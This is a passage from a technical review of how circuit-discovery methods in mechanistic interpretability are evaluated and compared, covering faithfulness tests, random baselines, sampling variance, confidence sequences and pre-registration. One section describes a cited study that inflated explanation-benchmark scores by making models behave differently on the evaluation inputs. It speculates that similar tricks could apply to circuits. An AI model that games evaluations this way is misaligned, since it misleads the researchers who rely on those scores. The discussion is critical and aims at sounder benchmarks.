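The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the candidate with the damage from ablating a random circuit. Ablating the candidate did more damage than ablating an equally large random selection of the edges outside it. But when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole model, ablating the candidate did not always do more damage. On IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the candidate did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with counterfactual ones, but not when they were replaced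 with zeros. This is probably because ablating the entire model gives an ordinary run on the counterfactual prompt, whereas ablating only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. On the scale above, such a circuit would have a necessity greater than 1, so a very high necessity score is not automatically good.

Later work has reused the sufficiency test. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. They report that CD-T's circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, which had 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the model's nodes respectively, were more faithful than 80% of random circuits. This held even when the random circuits had up to about 60% of the nodes for IOI and Greater-Than, and 80% for Docstring.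 They write that they repeated the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits per size, the sample is too small to support the 80% claim statistically, because a circuit that beats only 80% of random circuits would still beat all ten with a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or 11%.

The baseline is most informative when a discovery method does badly. Wu and Barez ran EAP-IG on single astronomy questions from MMLU and compared it with randomly chosen edges. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the graph, to outperform random selection, so the faithfulness scores of its smaller circuits are not evidence in favour of the method.

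How the builder draws the random circuits also matters. A small set of edges drawn independently rarely connects the input to the output, so random paths between the two are a fairer comparison. A stricter baseline would also match the number of edges in each layer, so that a method can't beat it merely by choosing more edges from late layers.

### Does faithfulness choose the better circuit?

Researchers usually test a circuit on held-out prompts to check that it doesn't fit only the data used to find it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used held-out prompts to test the faithfulness score itself. They compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size to see whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts.

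Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on 100 validation prompts. Their measure of behaviour, $Q$, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. (On Greater-Than, it is the share of completions in which the second year is later than the first.) $Q$ always uses resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts in turn, whereas $F$ uses resample, mean or zero ablation. If $B$ is the circuit with the better behaviour and $W$ the worse one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

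$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

A score that had nothing to do with $Q$ would misrank about half of all pairs without ties.

Of the 14 tasks, four had circuits that researchers had found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. The other ten came from InterpBench. To test the score without any discovery method, Geng and colleagues made their own candidate circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a reference circuit with others from outside it, keeping the circuit's size constant.

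With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four hand-studied tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. With zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a $Q$ that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation on IOI, where faithfulness wrongly ranked an edited circuit above the published one in 3.9% of cases with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

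They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task, each time on new prompts, and cut every circuit to the size of the reference. Edge-SP is the version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges. The table covers the four hand-studied tasks and pairs of circuits from the same method:

| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$, resample ablation |
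|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The losses in the last column are small. On IOI, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so a loss of 1.10 points corresponds to about three answers. Some of these reversals may therefore be errors in $Q$ rather than in faithfulness. Large losses were rare with resample ablation. Faithfulness misranked 2,879 of about 50,500 pairs of edited circuits on the hand-studied tasks, and 333 of the misranked pairs had a loss of at least five points.

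Changing the metric did not solve the problem. On the discovered circuits, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the difference in probability 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for the KL divergence. On edited IOI circuits with zero ablation, the logit difference misranked 79% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for the KL divergence. Geng and colleagues count a higher logit difference as better even when it exceeds the model's, so the 79% may reflect the same overshoot problem that affects CPR.

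### Is the yardstick any better?

All this assumes that $Q$ identifies the better circuit, but $Q$ also depends on an ablation. Geng and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this assumption. The reference circuits score highly, with 97.3% to 100% on InterpBench and 99% on IOI. $Q$ also falls as they replace more of a reference circuit's edges. For IOI, it averaged 99.0% after they replaced one edge, 66.2% after 20% of the edges and 47.7% after 75%.

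This shows that $Q$ detects serious damage, but not that it compares two nearly equal circuits correctly. On Docstring, $Q$ is also hard to interpret, because the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers and the circuits from Edge-SP average 37%.

The results with zero ablation mostly show that two ablations give different results, which Miller and colleagues had already found. In one InterpBench task, faithfulness ranked an edited circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons with zero ablation and 1.1% with resample ablation. Gupta and colleagues trained these models with resample ablation, so the built-in circuits need not hold under zero ablation. Across all 14 tasks, faithfulness with resample ablation never ranked an edited circuit above the reference if its $Q$ was five or more points lower.

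With resample ablation, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of intervention, so any disagreement between them must come from the metric, the choice of prompts or noise. The KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, while $Q$ depends only on the answer, which can change after a small shift in probability or stay the same after a large one. The two measures can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Geng and colleagues claim only that faithfulness can fail to predict behaviour, not that it picks the wrong mechanism.

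They attribute the reversals to context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replaced signals rather than because it resembles the model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They required faithfulness to misrank each pair on both sets of prompts, which removes many accidental reversals. They then restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether the circuit with the higher $Q$ now scored higher on faithfulness.

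It did so in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation. For each pair, the search tried up to 50 random sets of connections and counted a set only if it corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and again on the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections into a single node.

The experiment shows that the signals around a circuit affect which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that restoration corrects an error, because 50 attempts give a ranking many chances to flip. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration reverses a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute.

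A benchmark can use faithfulness with resample ablation to separate good circuits from badly damaged ones, but shouldn't use it to choose between circuits with nearly equal scores. Reporting answer agreement on held-out prompts alongside the KL divergence takes little extra computation, because both come from running the same circuits.

### Six groups of tests in one library

CircuitKIT, the library that also builds contrast pairs, packages several views behind a single command. Seth and colleagues call them pillars:

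- **Causal patching** replaces the signals outside the circuit with counterfactual activations and computes the usual faithfulness score.
- **Ablation faithfulness** does the same with zeros or averages.
- **Stability** compares the circuits that a method finds on different samples of prompts.
- **Robustness** repeats the patching test on altered prompts, such as paraphrases.
- **Baseline comparison** tests the circuit against random circuits, and against the components with the largest weights, at the same size.
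- **Generalisation** divides the circuit's faithfulness on a related task by its faithfulness on the original one.

For random circuits, the library reports a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's score exceeds the random average:

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-\bar{y}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Causal patching and ablation faithfulness both test sufficiency. None of the package's six groups includes a test that ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, and tests for completeness and minimality are also missing. A benchmark builder who adopts the package has to add these tests.

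Tests of the same circuit often disagree. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, a circuit from EAP-IG scored a perfect 1.00 with patching but only 0.24 with zero ablation, and it did 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the experiments removed only 30% of the components, and a circuit that keeps 70% of a model has a good chance of working whichever components it keeps.

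The two tests conflict more sharply for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 nodes and recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under patching. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, its normalised score was −2.61, which means the isolated circuit leaned more towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones. If the library had cut scores off at zero, as some metrics do, this reversal would have looked like an ordinary failure.

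Comparing a circuit with a reference circuit can reveal differences that patching and ablation scores miss. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CD-T scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation, yet its 15 highest-ranked components included 12 MLP blocks and none of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues took as the reference. CD-T had closely matched hand-found circuits when Hsu and colleagues restricted it to attention heads, with an average AUROC of 0.97, but allowing MLP blocks reduced the agreement to zero.

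### Usefulness in a later intervention

A circuit should also help someone change the model. CircuitKIT can use a circuit to select which components to delete, store at lower precision or train further. Seth and colleagues tested whether a circuit's faithfulness predicts the success of these changes.

To test deletion, they ranked the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed the lowest-ranked 30%. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking and 57.1% with EAP-IG's, which was not much better than the 51.9% it kept with a random ranking. Across ten ways of ranking components, those with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy ($\rho = -0.78$).

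That correlation comes from one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes from task to task. Other interventions gave different results. When they stored less important components at lower precision, the ablation score predicted the preserved accuracy ($\rho = 0.73$, from only nine rankings), but the patching score did not. When they used a circuit to identify the important 30% of parameters and trained only those, the results were no better on average than with a random 30%.

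These results don't show that the circuits were wrong, because permanently deleting components tests the ranking of components across the whole model, including parts the circuits weren't meant to explain. A successful intervention doesn't prove that a circuit is right either, as the CircuitSteer experiments showed. If a benchmark's users plan to intervene on a model, the benchmark should include the same kind of intervention.

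### Higher scores without better explanations

Once researchers compete on a test, they may find ways to pass it that have nothing to do with its purpose. There is a precedent in older work on explanations that highlight the words a language model's prediction depends on. Two standard scores for these explanations resemble the tests for circuits. Sufficiency measures whether the model makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction worsens without them.

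Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised both scores without changing the model's predictions or its explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because a handful of highlighted words looks different from both normal text and the text that remains without them. A model can therefore behave one way on the highlighted words alone, another way on the remaining text, and as before on everything else. They also inflated EVAL-X, a pair of metrics designed to resist such tricks, by any amount they chose, using explanations that encode the label.

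Circuit discovery normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the first trick does not carry over directly. But ablation also creates unusual inputs, and a method that trains a mask to maximise faithfulness can select edges that happen to work well with the replaced signals, which is the same concern as context distortion. An analogue of the label trick seems possible for single-prompt circuits. A method that has access to the model's answer could pick edges that push towards that answer whatever the prompt. Testing the circuit on a prompt with a different answer would reveal this.

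Adding a necessity test doesn't rule out such tricks by itself, since Hsia and colleagues raised sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores at the same time. Varying the conditions helps more, for example by testing with an ablation that the discovery method did not use.

### Why the views need separate scores

| View | What the test does | Error it can detect | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
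| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and ablates the rest | Essential parts are missing | Redundant routes and idle parts go unnoticed |
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and keeps the rest | Another route lies outside the circuit | Backup heads lower the score, and components that every task needs raise it |
| Completeness | Removes the same parts from the circuit and the model | Backup or opposing parts are missing | The result depends on the search for damaging sets |
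| Minimality | Removes one part of the circuit at a time | The circuit contains superfluous parts | Parts that can replace each other all look superfluous |
| Random circuits | Compares the circuit with random ones of equal size | The score is no better than chance for that size | Disconnected random edges are too easy to beat |
| Held-out behaviour | Compares answers on new prompts | The circuit fits only the discovery prompts, or faithfulness prefers the worse circuit | The test still uses an ablation |
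| Later intervention | Prunes, steers or trains with the circuit | The circuit is no help in changing the model | Wrong edges can work, and right ones can fail |

Averaging these scores for a leaderboard hides the faults that a researcher needs to know about to improve a circuit. Suppose one circuit has a sufficiency of 0.95 and a necessity of 0.25, while another has 0.60 on both. Both average 0.60, but the first circuit works alone and probably leaves out a parallel route, while the second lacks parts that it needs even to work alone.

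An average also needs weights, and no choice of weights suits every user. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs high necessity, because any remaining route would still produce the behaviour. Someone who wants to understand the circuit may care more about minimality. Weighting CircuitKIT's six groups equally would count sufficiency twice and leave out necessity. The measures also use different scales, since faithfulness can be −2.61, a z-score has no upper limit, and the hypothesis tests give a pass or a fail. Converting them to a range from 0 to 1 would hide results like the reversed refusal circuit.

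Passing seven tests does not provide seven independent pieces of evidence. Most of these tests replace activations, and if they all take the replacements from the same counterfactual prompts, a flaw in those prompts can skew all their results in the same direction. A leaderboard with a single ranking can sort by one named measure, such as CMD, and show the others in adjacent columns, along with the ablation each one used.

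## Measuring uncertainty and comparing methods

Running EAP-IG on two samples of prompts from the same task usually produces different circuits. A discovered circuit is therefore an estimate that varies with the prompts sampled, the method's settings and, for methods that involve chance, the random seed. Its score also varies with the prompts in the test set. If a benchmark reports only one number per method, readers can't tell whether the leading method is better or scored higher by chance.

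### How much circuits change from sample to sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured this variation for EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, with IOI, Greater-Than and a simple subject–verb agreement task. They varied the discovery prompts by bootstrap resampling, by generating new datasets and by paraphrasing the prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts from an existing dataset with replacement, so some occur several times and others not at all.

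They calculated the edge overlap for each pair of circuits and the error for each circuit. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last two columns below exclude that task to keep the rows comparable.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap, all tasks | Overlap, IOI and Greater-Than | Error, IOI and Greater-Than |
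|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | – | 0.80 | 0.15 |

These averages combine very different results. Bootstrap resampling produced the same agreement circuit for GPT-2 small every time, while the model's IOI circuits had an average overlap of 0.67. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap was 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so pairs of circuits ranged from nearly identical to almost completely different.

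Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of data. But the low overlap under bootstrapping is odd, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. The errors on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also differ too much, at 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. This is probably because the bootstrap samples came from a ready-made dataset and the new ones from a generator, which may differ in size or content. On the agreement task, which apparently had only one source, the errors were nearly equal and the overlaps were closer (0.78 and 0.86). The 0.43 in the table may therefore exaggerate the effect of resampling alone.

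The circuits were also tiny. The procedure starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more only until some path connects the input to the output. With the usual settings, the IOI circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama had seven edges and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so it would be a poor explanation even if it were stable. At this size, small differences also lower the overlap a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/9, or 0.56. But larger circuits vary too, as Rai and colleagues showed when they found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of one set of prompts.

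Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues ablated edges exactly on individual prompts and found that an edge's effect on IOI in GPT-2 small differed between prompts. EAP's estimates varied more, relative to their average, than the exact effects did, so the gradient approximation adds more noise.

A stable method can still be wrong. In another experiment, the researchers created the counterfactual by adding noise to the token embeddings. As the noise increased, the circuits became less stable and less accurate, but above an amplitude of 0.5 they became more stable again while still performing poorly. A benchmark that reports stability should therefore always report a measure of quality too.

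Méloux and colleagues recommend that every study report the average overlap and the relative variation of the circuit error under bootstrap resampling. Publishing how often each edge appears is also useful. They collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, varying both the settings and the data. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and only 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits. These frequencies show which parts of a circuit a researcher can rely on, but not whether the circuits fall into two or more distinct groups, as Méloux and colleagues suspect for GPT-2 small. The benchmark should therefore also plot all the pairwise overlaps.

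### A steadier way to score edges

If part of the noise comes from the scoring method, a better method should reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this with CEAP, their conductance-based alternative to EAP-IG. If $a_k$ is an activation and $g_k$ the gradient of the task metric at step $k$ of $K$ between the counterfactual prompt and the clean one, the scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

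CEAP and EAP-IG can rank the same two activations in opposite orders. Suppose activation A rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the steps and then stays there. The metric's gradient with respect to A is 2 while A rises and 0 afterwards, so A adds 2 to the metric. Activation B rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 1.5, so it adds 1.5. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 1 by its average gradient of 1, so A scores 1 and ranks below B, which still scores 1.5.

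Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks contributions correctly when they add up, as in this example, and that integrated gradients can rank them incorrectly. Outputs in the residual stream add up, but later components process the sum nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of edges in a whole transformer.

The stability test covered GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. It ran CEAP and EAP-IG with 200 steps on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task, and compared each method's four circuits in pairs at many sizes. Each template was analysed separately because different templates can yield different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and they were about as faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

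This is good evidence that the scoring rule contributes to the variance, but it comes from only four samples. They give six pairs of circuits, and each circuit appears in three pairs, so the spread of the six overlaps understates the uncertainty of their average. A benchmark needs more samples, perhaps 20, to rank methods by stability.

### A procedure for comparing two methods

The fairest comparison gives both methods the same prompts at every stage:

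1. Set aside test prompts that neither method uses for discovery.
2. Draw about 20 discovery samples from the remaining prompts and run both methods on each. A method that involves chance gets a new seed each time.
3. Cut the circuits to the same sizes and run them all on the same test prompts. Store the results for every prompt.
4. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test prompts, calculate both methods' scores on it, and record the difference. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.
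5. Report the variation between discovery samples separately from the variation between test prompts.

The fourth step is a paired bootstrap, meaning that each draw uses the same prompts for both methods. The program has to recalculate the whole score for each draw instead of averaging the faithfulness of single prompts, because a few outliers can dominate that average. If many prompts share a template, the program should draw whole templates, because a hundred sentences from one template contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

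Pairing helps because a prompt that is hard for one method's circuit is often hard for the other's. If the two methods' results on single prompts have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between them has the standard deviation

$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.4 and the correlation is 0.8 (invented values). Then $\sigma_D$ is 0.253, and with 200 prompts the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.253/√200, or about ±0.035. The table shows the margin for other numbers of prompts, and when each method has its own test prompts, so that the correlation is zero.

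| Test prompts | Margin, same prompts for both | Margin, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.070 | ±0.157 |
| 200 | ±0.035 | ±0.078 |
| 1,000 | ±0.016 | ±0.035 |
| 10,000 | ±0.005 | ±0.011 |

In this example, pairing is worth as much as having five times as many prompts.

Many gaps on MIB's leaderboard are small compared with these margins. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5, which has 50 test prompts, the seven methods with published results have CMDs between 0.04 and 0.08, so a margin of ±0.07 could not separate the best from the worst. The leading entries on IOI often differ by only 0.01. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 2,460 prompts, and a real difference of 0.01 would still go undetected half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,000 prompts. A benchmark builder can easily generate that many IOI sentences, but multiple-choice questions take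 more work.

The real standard deviations may differ from 0.4 and surely vary between tasks. A benchmark should publish every method's results for each prompt, because readers can't calculate a paired interval from two averages alone.

CMD is also biased near its best value. It counts every distance from 1 as positive, so noise can only make a perfect circuit look worse. If a circuit's true faithfulness is exactly 1 and its results vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, its measured faithfulness on 50 prompts will still differ from 1 by about 0.045 on average. Two methods with a CMD of 0.04 on such a test set might therefore both be perfect. Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable this close to CMD's minimum.

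### Separating the two kinds of variance

More test prompts reduce only one of the two uncertainties. If a comparison uses $R$ discovery samples and $n$ test prompts, the margin for the average difference between the methods is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{disc}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{disc}}$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one discovery sample to another. Suppose it is 0.05, again an invented value. With one discovery sample and 200 test prompts, the margin is ±0.104. Increasing the test set to 10,000 prompts reduces it only to ±0.098, whereas 20 discovery samples with the original 200 test prompts reduce it to ±0.041. With a single discovery sample, the researcher can't even estimate $\sigma_{\text{disc}}$, so the published interval would be ±0.035 and far too narrow.

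Someone who wants to use one particular circuit needs to know only how uncertain that circuit's score is, but comparing methods also requires knowing how much scores vary among the circuits each method finds. Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring each circuit on the prompts used to find it, so their error figures can't separate these two sources of variance.

MIB's multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts, so discovery variance may be the bigger problem there. It could help explain gaps that seem too large to come from chance in the test set, such as the poor CMD of the improved edge selection in Llama-3.1 8B. Repeating the discovery on bootstrap samples of the 110 prompts would test this with little compute.

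### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, 95% intervals would still suggest a difference in 1.4 pairs on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of comparisons. In the example with 200 prompts, it widens the margin from ±0.035 to ±0.056. A builder who only needs to compare each new method with one baseline corrects for seven comparisons, so the margins are narrower than with all 28.

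Comparing methods across tasks requires a different calculation, because more prompts don't make up for a small number of tasks. On CPR, EAP-IG beat plain EAP in all eleven combinations of task and model. If the methods were equally good and the combinations independent, the probability of either method winning all eleven would be only 0.1%. The combinations share models and tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. On CMD, EAP-IG had four wins, three losses and four ties, which is no evidence of a difference.

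Choosing the best of several runs is also a form of multiple comparison. A team that runs its method with 20 seeds and submits the circuit with the highest test score will overstate the method's quality. It should choose the circuit using validation prompts and score it once on the test set.

### Looking at results along the way

All the intervals so far assume that the researcher decides on the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people often check the score after every few hundred prompts and stop when it looks convincing, which makes a false finding more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%, and with unlimited checks a false finding is eventually certain.

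Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks and whenever they decide to stop. The method estimates an average score and makes these assumptions:

- Every score lies between 0 and 1, if necessary after clipping.
- The researcher states which prompts and which interventions the average covers.
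- The tests are independent random draws from these prompts and interventions.
- The circuit and the score stay the same throughout.

The simple version divides the total permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. The look after $n$ tests gets the share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The half-width of the interval is then

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

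After 2,000 tests, this gives a 95% interval of ±0.070. If the results are checked only once, at a point planned in advance, the interval is ±0.030, so allowing the test to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

A second version, based on betting, is usually much narrower. Each possible average $m$ is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with one coin and bets on whether each new score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ whose gambler has reached 20. When the scores vary little, gamblers facing a wrong $m$ reach 20 coins quickly, so the interval shrinks fast.

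Asiaee tested both versions on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference restored when the circuit's clean activations replace those in a counterfactual run. The table shows how many prompts the betting version needed to establish that the average score was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Circuit | Average score | Prompts for 0.90 | Prompts for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
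| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, the simple version needed 1,875 prompts to establish 0.90 and could not establish 0.95 within 2,000. After 2,000 prompts, the half-width was about 0.005 for the betting method and 0.070 for the simple version.

The choice of version can also decide whether a comparison finds a difference. Asiaee compressed a small handwritten-digit classifier in several ways and used a paired test to compare two of the compressed networks. The difference was 0.033, with a half-width of 0.016 for the betting interval and 0.067 for the simple one, so only the betting interval excludes zero. To check how often the intervals contain the true value, Asiaee ran 500 trials per setting on the same network, including trials that checked the results after every ten tests and stopped at the first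 apparent finding. The simple intervals always contained the true value. The betting intervals contained it in at least 93% of trials and, according to Asiaee, never less often than the stated rate.

The IOI results also illustrate that a precise interval gives little information about the mechanism. Three name mover heads score almost as well as 13 heads because this is a denoising test, which a circuit can pass with only the last step of the computation. Clipping also hides overshoot, as the cap in CRS does. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the metric measures the right thing.

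Researchers may also want to run more of the tests where a circuit seems to fail. The method allows this by giving those tests less weight in the average, so the estimate still applies to the original mix of tests. In the digit network, this targeted sampling did not reduce the number of tests needed. To show that one compressed network fell short of 0.70, simple random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the best targeted sampling needed 118. To show that another reached 0.90, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 and targeted sampling 1,708. These figures are rough because each comes from only five runs, but they give no reason to prefer targeted sampling for a benchmark's main score.

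Confidence sequences suit tasks like IOI, where a generator can supply new prompts for as long as the test continues. A fixed set of 50 questions would run out before the betting version could establish even 0.90 for the circuits in the table.

They also don't cover the most common kind of repeated looking, where the researcher changes the circuit after seeing where it fails. Each new version is a new target, and its score on the old prompts will be too high because those prompts influenced its design. The researcher has to test each version on fresh prompts and, with ten versions, allow each test only a 0.5% chance of error to keep the total at 5%.

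## Fixing the protocol before the results are seen

Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons are valid only if they account for every analysis the researcher tried. In circuit discovery, she can usually defend several ablations, metrics, circuit sizes and sets of prompts. If she chooses among them after seeing the scores, the result partly reflects what she hoped to find, even if she didn't intend to deceive anyone. Pre-registration removes this freedom by requiring her to record the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules in a time-stamped document before she sees any results.

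### How flexible analysis produces findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed psychologists how much it matters to fix the protocol in advance. The paper reports simulated experiments in which there was no real effect. The researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender or drop a condition, all of which were common practice. When the researcher could do all four, about 61% of the experiments produced a significant result at the 5% level.

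Benchmarks carry the same risk. A researcher who compares two equally good discovery methods on five unrelated scores, testing each at the 5% level, has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The chance is lower for real scores, because they are correlated.

In their study of word frequency, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found only in one frequency band's circuit helped more on that band than on the others. With resample ablation, the advantage was small but statistically significant in all five models. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model, although it was larger than with resample ablation in three of them. They published both results, but a paper that reported only one ablation method could have supported either conclusion, depending on the method.

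In multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, the researcher lists the reasonable options for each analysis choice, runs every combination (called a specification) and reports the whole distribution of results. This shows how much the choices matter, whereas pre-registration commits the researcher to one specification. The two work well together if the researcher pre-registers the list of options, because a researcher who writes the list after seeing the results can still leave out the inconvenient ones.

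### What machine learning has tried

Pre-registration began with clinical trials. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual steps: researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped platform, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any divergence in the final paper. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drew up questions that such a plan should answer for different kinds of language research. They also argued for registered reports, a stricter form in which reviewers judge the plan before the experiments are run.

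NeurIPS hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that these were in fact registered reports, since the organisers defined pre-registration as accepting a paper before its experiments are run. Registered reports require enough qualified reviewers, whereas ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party willing to time-stamp a document, so a benchmark builder can do it without anyone's permission.

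*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) says that searching over settings until a desired result appears is like p-hacking, the repeated analysis of data in search of significance. It suggests two ways to answer the common objection to pre-registration that machine-learning researchers can't know the right settings in advance. The plan can fix the tuning procedure instead of the final settings, or researchers can explore freely first, as long as they keep that work separate from the confirmatory test.

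Both remedies suit circuit discovery. Nobody knows the right ACDC threshold for a new model, but Bayat Makou and colleagues show how to limit the choice. They set each model's threshold using only the control condition, comparing 11 candidates by circuit size and KL divergence. A registered plan would also include the exact rule for picking one of the 11. Developing a new discovery method can remain exploratory, because only the final comparison needs a plan.

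### Why a hidden test set is not enough

Machine learning already uses private test sets as a safeguard. MIB keeps one, so a team can't adjust its method to the test prompts. Repeated submissions weaken this protection because a team learns something about the hidden data from every score, but limiting submissions mostly solves that.

A hidden test set doesn't stop researchers from choosing the metric that favours their method. EAP-IG clearly beats plain EAP on CPR but not on CMD. Even if both scores came from a hidden test set, a team that wanted to promote EAP-IG could report only CPR in its abstract. It could also drop a task on which its method failed, or decide after seeing the results that only small circuits mattered. MIB limits this by publishing both scores for every method, but researchers can still choose which one to emphasise in their papers.

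A team can follow a registered plan faithfully and still report an inflated score, because it could have tuned its method on the public test prompts for months before registering. A benchmark therefore needs hidden prompts as well as a registered analysis.

### A registered grid of 15,840 specifications

A single-author study published in August 2026 combined pre-registration with a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery. It started from the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems document how those systems reach their decisions. The question was whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they examined the same model with the same software but different defensible settings.

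The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. The author registered a grid of seven analytic choices, including the metric, ablation and seed, and took every option from a published implementation. The full grid had 15,840 specifications. For each one, the author used a rule fixed in advance to choose the circuit size, then a program to describe the circuit in a standard statement, including its layers and size. The program was deterministic so that the wording of the statements could not add any variation.

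Of these specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Two drawn at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time, and the most common statement came from only 41.1% of them. The author proposes that a claim is fit to file at a tolerance of $\alpha$ if the most common statement has a share of at least $1-\alpha$, so a tolerance of 5% would require at least 95% agreement.

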